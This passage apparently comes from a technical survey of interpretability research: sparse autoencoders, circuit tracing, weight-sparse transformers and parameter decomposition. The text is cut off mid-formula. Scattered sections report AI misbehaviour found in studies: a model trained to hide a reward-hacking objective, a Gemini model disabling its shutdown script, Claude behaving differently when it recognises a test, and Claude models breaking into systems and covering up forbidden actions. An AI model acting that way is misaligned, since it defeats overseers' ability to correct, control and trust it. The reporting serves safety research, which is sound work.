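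One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest. The neuron that best matched the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so studying single neurons would not have revealed the feature. Subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. This is good evidence that the model used the feature, because the SAE was trained without information about what the rest of the model did with the activations. The feature did not respond to the common Arabic prefix "al-", which activated a different feature.

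The researchers had learned from the SoLU ratings not to rely on strong activations alone. One of them rated 162 features and neurons at every level of activation, without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning the rater couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented.

To find out how much of the layer the dictionary captured, they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's output and compared the damage with removing the layer altogether:

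share recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with the SAE / rise in loss without the layer)

The 4,096 features recovered 79%, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these figures. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would require more features than the last.

They also trained an SAE on a version of the model with its weights shuffled. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. So the features of the trained model reflected something it had learned, not just patterns in the text.

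Larger dictionaries split features into more specific ones. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64 text, the 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and larger dictionaries had more. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues thought a small dictionary might usefully summarize a larger set of true features. But what counts as one feature then depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

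### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main commercial models. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, all from one middle layer of the model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they fixed this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to errors in computer code, flattery or deception.

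The method still worked at a much larger scale, but the dictionary was far from complete. About 65% of the 34 million features never activated in a large sample of text. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

OpenAI's *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured how much the information lost by an SAE affects a model's performance. When researchers passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's training computation. A researcher who studies only the SAE's features therefore cannot see what accounts for the rest of GPT-4's capability.

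### Steering and detecting known concepts

Nobody knows which features a language model really has, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against a correct list. Several groups therefore tested whether SAEs helped with practical tasks, and compared them with simpler tools. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of two such tasks, run on Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. One task was detecting whether a text involved a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other was steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers bring in the concept.

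For each of 500 concepts per layer, they had a language model write examples, and gave the methods that needed training 72 texts with the concept and 72 without. The simplest method, difference-in-means, averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

direction = average with the concept − average without it

A researcher steers the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations, and detects the concept by measuring how far the activations point in that direction. The SAEs came ready-made from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection, with an automatically written description for each feature.

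A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of 1/rating. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so an answer that keeps mentioning the bridge but ignores the question scores 0. Wu and colleagues picked the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

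For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training of its weights). Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection and also beat SAEs at steering. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts tested came from descriptions of the SAEs' own features.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted this. When they used labelled examples to choose and describe the features, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. So the poor scores seem to have come partly from inaccurate feature labels rather than bad directions. But SAEs were attractive because they find features without labelled examples, and anyone who has such examples can also use difference-in-means, which doesn't require an SAE.

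In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing SAEs on a task where they thought SAEs might have an advantage. The task was to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations at one point in the model, trained on labelled examples. A probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a classifier made from a few meaningful features to avoid this and do better on unfamiliar prompts, so the main test used new datasets and new jailbreaks.

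| Detector | Training data | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit it | Much worse |
| About 20 SAE features | Fitted it | Distinctly worse |

Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded information relevant to harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the SAE had missed a concept the model represents, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe was combining many small clues.

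*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, tested probes in difficult conditions and reached a similar conclusion. SAEs performed better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers recall being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they compared them with a strong enough alternative.

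### Random baselines

These tasks measured usefulness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual quality measures could distinguish a good SAE from a largely random one. Adebayo and colleagues had asked a similar question about saliency maps.

They began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which sets the limit across a batch of inputs, found three of the 3,200, even though its reconstructions explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other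 three designs found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

For a real model, they used Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and trained SAEs with some parts held at random values. The "frozen decoder" had random feature directions that could not change. The "frozen encoder" had random weights for deciding when each feature came on. The "soft-frozen decoder" started with random directions and could adjust them, but the cosine between each direction and its starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above. They compared these with ordinary SAEs on four measures:

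| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activations from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, a successful change might make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak French.

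The close matches on reconstruction and editing came from the soft-frozen decoder, whose directions could still move a long way from their random starting points towards real features. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. With fully frozen directions, the variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

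The result for detecting concepts is harder to dismiss. In one comparison, fully random directions and trained ones both reached 70% accuracy. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing. Clearly beating their baselines would be better evidence for a new SAE design than high scores alone.

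### Searching for the unexpected

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these tests start with a concept someone has already named. A researcher who knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe, but an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) similarly recommends SAEs for discovery and labelled datasets for studying something already identified. It credits SAEs with discovering, for example, internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing.

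Smith and colleagues reported a small example of discovery alongside their negative results. They used SAE features to find that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and they corrected the data. The correction slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to rely on the brackets. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also use simple methods to find similar faults in datasets. Discovery is harder to score than detection, and scoring it still requires comparing the results with what a researcher would have found without the SAE.

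### Transcoders and the replacement model

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, but it doesn't show how the features there produce those at the next point. A transcoder does, because it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input through a set of sparse features. It can therefore replace the layer.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this to a whole model. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones:

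output of MLP layer n ≈ sum over features in layers 1 to n of (activation × the feature's direction for layer n)

Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention heads, produces a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

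A copy that is wrong half the time can't explain everything the model does, so they corrected it separately for each prompt they studied:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record where each attention head looks and the factors by which the normalisation steps scale the activations, then hold both fixed.
2. For every layer and token, calculate the original MLP output minus the transcoder's output. Add this difference, called the error term, to the replacement model.
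3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention and scaling fixed, this is the feature's activation times a constant weight.
4. Remove the features and connections with little effect on the answer, and draw the rest as a diagram, called an attribution graph.

Suppose a late feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives a total input of 4.0. A "Texas" feature supplies 2.0, a feature for naming capitals supplies 1.4, and error terms supply 0.6. Then 15% of the input comes from computation that the transcoder did not capture, and the graph cannot show what that computation was.

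The corrected replacement model always gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, because the error terms make up any difference. The match is therefore no evidence that the explanation is right. An attribution graph also covers only one prompt and, like Friedman and colleagues' simplified transformers, may not hold for others. Intervening on the original model is a better test of the explanation.

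### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities or worked out the state first.

The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these promoted "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activated others that promoted the names of capitals in general, including "Austin". A weaker connection ran directly from Dallas to "Austin". The researchers had grouped related features by hand and given each group a label such as "Texas".

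They then tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features, the model named other state capitals. When they swapped in California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since the direct route from Dallas would not have led to Sacramento.

The same work found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it can represent a candidate for the final rhyme before starting the second line. For example, after a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were already active.

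Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular positions, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model. When the interesting part of a computation is how those patterns form, the graph can miss the explanation completely. The published examples are therefore selected successes, though the interventions support the particular claims made about them.

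### A blind search for a hidden objective

Anthropic tested whether such tools help people find a problem without knowing what it is beforehand. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a language model an objective and trained it not to reveal that objective. They first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, whatever the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that were described only in the documents, as if it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

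Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. They knew that it might have a worrying objective, but not what the objective was. Three teams had its weights, its training data and SAEs, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only chat with the model and did not find it.

This was a more realistic test than recognising a concept from a list, and SAE features led investigators towards the answer. But the fourth team lacked the training data and weights as well as the SAEs, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the SAEs added. Searching the training data by meaning was also effective by itself. A fairer comparison would have given one team everything except the SAEs. Four teams are also too few to measure the size of any advantage.

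### Describing activations in sentences

A newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training minimises

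loss = average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction

The description takes the place of the SAE's list of features. This loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, then penalised the writer for moving too far from its earlier style. After this preparation, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

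The descriptions helped researchers diagnose a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They suggested that the model had represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

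They also tested a description by editing it. In the description for the couplet about the rabbit, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to Claude Opus 4.6's activations changed the rhyme about half the time, though some of the new lines made little sense. So the description had some connection to what the model wrote next.

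The descriptions can also contain false statements. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in neighbouring tokens. Korznikov and colleagues' warning about SAEs applies here too, since a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Readers may also find a fluent false sentence more persuasive than an unlabelled feature.

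Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the model with the hidden objective again. Agents with the new tool found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents without it, and could sometimes do so without seeing the training data, which removes one weakness of the earlier experiment. But researchers had planted the objective, and a problem that arises by accident may be harder to recognise.

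### The laboratories' priorities in 2025 and 2026

Smith and colleagues announced in 2025 that Google DeepMind's team would put less effort into SAEs. They thought SAEs had some use, but that a major advance should have produced clear wins more easily. By December the team had also given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, in favour of problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out this change, recommends measuring progress on a concrete task and trying simple methods first.

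In one of its examples, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions to finish its task and to allow the shutdown had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and nobody needed to examine its activations.

Another example did require access to the inside of a model. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAEs did not produce a better direction than simpler steering methods.

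The Google DeepMind team accepts that more ambitious work might still succeed, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. A method that fails to beat a linear probe today could be an early version of something much better. But the team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstructions without learning whether this made the SAEs more useful, and didn't want to repeat that.

Anthropic kept trying for longer to decompose models into readable parts. Its researchers were still developing SAEs in June 2026, when Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) introduced a version in *Circuits Updates* that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in *Circuits Updates* an improved "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The lens uses one linear calculation per layer, so it is much simpler than an attribution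 graph.

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term plan of understanding models completely. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know why.

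## From 2025: transformers trained with mostly zero weights

Anthropic's researchers had tried to make neurons readable by limiting which of them could be active. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead limited the connections between neurons. They trained language models in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few inputs and outputs to trace. This should discourage superposition, because if a concept is spread over many neurons, every later part of the model that uses it needs a connection to each of them, and a sparse model has few connections to spare. The method is intrinsic because people read the same weights that the model uses to compute its output.

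### Training with a fixed number of weights

The models are small transformers, most of them with eight layers, trained on Python code that other OpenAI models had written. Each training step has two parts:

1. Make an ordinary update to every weight, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the weights furthest from zero and set the rest back to zero.

Training starts with all the weights nonzero, and the number of nonzero weights falls until about halfway through. A weight that has become zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers could therefore make a model wider without giving it more nonzero weights. They also added an ordinary dense table of which token tends to follow which, so the model didn't have to use its few connections to memorise this.

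A transformer trained with mostly zero weights has to learn methods that need few connections. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers mostly removed weights from networks that had already learned to use all of them.

To measure how readable the results were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. Every node got a switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. An optimiser sets the switches to minimise

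task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c is the price of a node. The researchers kept the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. When the researchers instead switched off only the circuit, the rest of the model did the task badly. So the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least by this method of ablation.

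### Closing a string

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark, roughly as follows (the numbers are simplified):

| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | 1 | +1 |
| Opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

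The first neuron's output determines which position a later attention head attends to, and the second's determines what the head copies. At the end of the string, the head attends to the position where the detector is on and copies the +1 or −1 from there. A +1 makes a closing double quote more likely, and a −1 makes a closing single quote more likely.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also responded to different things elsewhere. The circuit therefore explains how the model closes strings without fully explaining any of the parts it uses.

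### A prediction about long lists

Another task was to decide whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit for this task has seven nodes and four edges. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel's value over all the tokens so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

An average is a poor way to count. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. These numbers are invented:

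| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two | One |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then produced them in the complete model, with nothing switched off. Long lists also confused dense models of similar ability. These successful predictions are better evidence than the size of the circuit, because predicting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs is a stricter test.

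The researchers studied only three circuits this closely, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. They also edited the bracket circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling others to compensate. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly readable.

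### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more possible places for the connections. But the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as a dense model of the same ability. This is partly because weights scattered irregularly among zeros make poor use of the fastest units on AI chips. The H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but the researchers think sparse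 models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way.

The researchers hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and to look for the same patterns in ordinary models. They accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

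Finding a small circuit that does a task doesn't show that the complete model does the task the same way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In this test, a researcher replaces the activation of any supposedly irrelevant node with its activation on other, randomly chosen text, and swaps activations that supposedly mean the same thing. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Freezing a node at its average is a weaker test, because the node never takes the values it would have on real text.

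In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work with models trained on short stories in a children's style and found more serious problems. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third, and the circuits looked readable. But the pruning could also find circuits for things the model had never learned to do. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) cites the replication, which Turner and Wu supervised, as a warning against judging circuits only by their size and task loss.

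One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task. A method that finds only what a model already does should not have found a circuit for the nonsense task.

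Some nodes also changed their roles when the rest of the model was switched off. One responded to male names in the complete model and to female names in the pruned one. In another case, an attention head that attended back to the name in the complete model attended equally to every word in the pruned circuit. This still worked because the circuit used only channels that were nearly inactive on other words.

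The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", meaning Leo. The pruning examples always had one male and one female name, so two rules gave the right answer:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the opposite of the pronoun that matches the second name.

If both names are female, the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". The larger of the sparse models was right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target loss. Many of those circuits used the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts, so anyone who studied one of them would have made a false prediction about the model.

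Layer normalisation is part of the problem. Switching off most of the nodes reduces the total activation, so layer normalisation scales up what remains, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. When the researcher fixed the scaling at its values in the complete model, the circuits became much larger. They then handled same-gender prompts better in the larger model but worse in a smaller one, so layer normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

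These results count against the pruning method, but the researcher did not conclude that training with sparse weights was a mistake. The researcher proposed choosing a measure of faithfulness, pruning for that as well as for size, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Causal scrubbing might provide such a measure, though it may be too strict. The replication also switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, as OpenAI did. The researcher later thought averages might have been more faithful, but using them could require around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. OpenAI's bracket circuit has independent support, since predictions based on it held for the complete model.

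Ordinary models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for cases where two different circuits both come within a small margin of the complete model's accuracy, as many did in the exclusive-or networks described earlier. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran four automatic methods for finding circuits on 14 tasks and compared circuits of equal size. A circuit with a higher score on standard faithfulness measures sometimes behaved worse on new examples than another circuit the same method had already found.

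### Removing weights after training

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether deleting most of a dense model's weights after training makes it simpler, using transformers that classify photographs. If it did, getting a simple model would take much less computation than training with mostly zero weights. Zhang limited the enlarging effect of normalisation, searched for circuits that reproduced the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and compared only circuits that matched their models equally well.

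In the original model, the circuit for a class of object, such as "American alligator", contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. After Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and retrained the model to recover accuracy, the circuits were 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points larger. They contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole model had fewer weights.

OpenAI's sixteenfold figure also counts weights, so it may exaggerate how much simpler the computation is. But the replication counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two tasks. Zhang's models were also much less sparse than OpenAI's and worked on images, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that any benefit comes from training with few connections rather than deleting connections afterwards.

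### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

They set the weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and showed these to a language model. It wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at what the tokens had in common. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the best guess was "the token is *import* or *from*", two Python keywords.

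To score a guess, they switched the weight off everywhere except on the tokens that fitted it:

recovery = 1 − (rise in loss with the weight on only for those tokens / rise in loss with the weight off everywhere)

They then left the weight on only for the other tokens and called the result the inverse. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse, so the score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse.

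Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the weight is on only where the description applies, the loss rises by 0.0001, so recovery is 0.9. If it is on only where the description doesn't apply, the loss rises by 0.0008, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. The pass mark was 0.75, and a description could not apply to more than half of all tokens.

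The language model might have described patterns that appeared only by chance in the text it saw, so the researchers tested each description on new text. The stricter version used ten separate samples and required the average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Weights | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | Sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model from the replication | Sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
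| Story model from the replication | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general model | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Six times as many weights passed the strict test of readability in the sparse story model as in the other one. About a quarter of the weights that mattered most in the sparse models passed.

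Most nonzero weights failed even in the best model. Some may have a clear role that the short programs could not express, because nearly all the programs looked only at a token and its neighbours. A weight that matters inside an unfinished string, or when the text is about a person, would probably fail. The percentages varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

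A description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine nonzero input weights had different descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. These descriptions add detail to the label "detects digits", but they don't show what the model does with the information.

### Bridges from a dense model to a sparse one

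Training a leading model with sparse weights is too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to connect sparse models to existing dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" between them before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

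The researchers tested the bridges by changing one readable channel in the sparse model and translating that change to the dense model. In text with a double-quoted string, they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

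These are two hand-picked channels in a dense model with only four layers. The sparse model is also a surrogate for the dense one, so it might reach the same predictions in a different way. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by bridging only a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception.

A cheaper route is to rewrite the dense model's own weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

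W ≈ AB

This splits each matrix into two factors with a row of new units between them, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, replacing one matrix this way gave circuits with fewer connections than the alternatives tested. Fitting the two factors took less than 1% of the data that those alternatives needed. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model, the errors built up and they had to retrain the nonzero values. They judged circuits by freezing units at their average values, so the replication's doubts about small circuits apply here too.

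### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition also works on the weights of a finished model, but it aims to find the separate mechanisms within them. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction and writes the result in one other direction. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

output 1 = 3x₁ + x₂

output 2 = x₁ + 3x₂

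The layer's four weights are all nonzero, but the layer is also the sum of two pieces. One adds 2(x₁ + x₂) to both outputs. The other adds x₁ − x₂ to the first output and subtracts it from the second. For the input (1, 1), the second piece contributes nothing, so the first produces the whole output of (4, 4). For (1, −1), the first piece contributes nothing. Each of these inputs therefore uses only one of the two pieces, even though all four weights seem to matter for every input.

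*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) aims for simple pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible necessary for any one input. To check which pieces are necessary for an input, the method removes random amounts of the others and tests whether the output changes.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) made this check harder to pass. Its method, developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. If two supposedly unneeded pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing and they seem irrelevant, but removing only one shows that the model depends on them. The replication's pruning always switched off everything outside the circuit at once, so it could not detect such pairs.

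They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but needed only about 10,000, with about 205 in use for an average token. Allowing more pieces did not make the method split them further, whereas larger SAE and transcoder dictionaries do split their features. But when they ran only the pieces marked as necessary, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had already reached that loss after 8–12% of its training, so the description is missing much of what the model learned later.

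They then compared two ways of finding a circuit. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Simple pruning found six pieces that, on their own, raised this to 0.895. The six formed a simple explanation, in which four carried the fact that a princess is female to the word "lost" and the other two used "lost" to predict a pronoun. But when the researchers removed a set of supposedly irrelevant pieces, chosen to do the most damage, the probability fell below 0.0005.

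Pruning with the harder check gave a circuit of 150 pieces, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of attack. This circuit included the six-piece account, but the researchers did not try to explain the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the earlier research on circuits made the same mistake of underestimating how much of a model is involved.

Even their own decomposition fails if the search for damaging removals runs long enough. It isn't clear how much searching a decomposition should withstand, because a long search can also do damage by using random noise in parts of the model unrelated to the input. They therefore can't yet say whether explanations of single sentences will combine into an explanation of the whole model.

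The researchers chose emoticons for a practical test because a few pieces of the model seemed to deal with nothing else. They edited one piece by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, also worked and had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples, but with only ten it harmed the model's handling of unrelated text more than the hand edit did.

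### Interference weights

Superposition is another reason to expect many connections in a dense model to be unnecessary. When a feature writes to the residual stream to promote one word, it also slightly promotes or suppresses every word whose direction overlaps with that word's. Researchers call these accidental connections interference weights when they are useless or harmful. If researchers could identify and remove all the interference weights, the remaining connections might form a sparse, readable version of the model.

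Turner and colleagues looked for them in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder to describe its MLP layer as 4,096 features, then wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million in total.

In one example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It does little harm because other parts of the model strongly suppress "utions". Still, someone who read the largest weights first would start with a meaningless connection.

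They therefore measured each connection's effect on the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ × average variance of a

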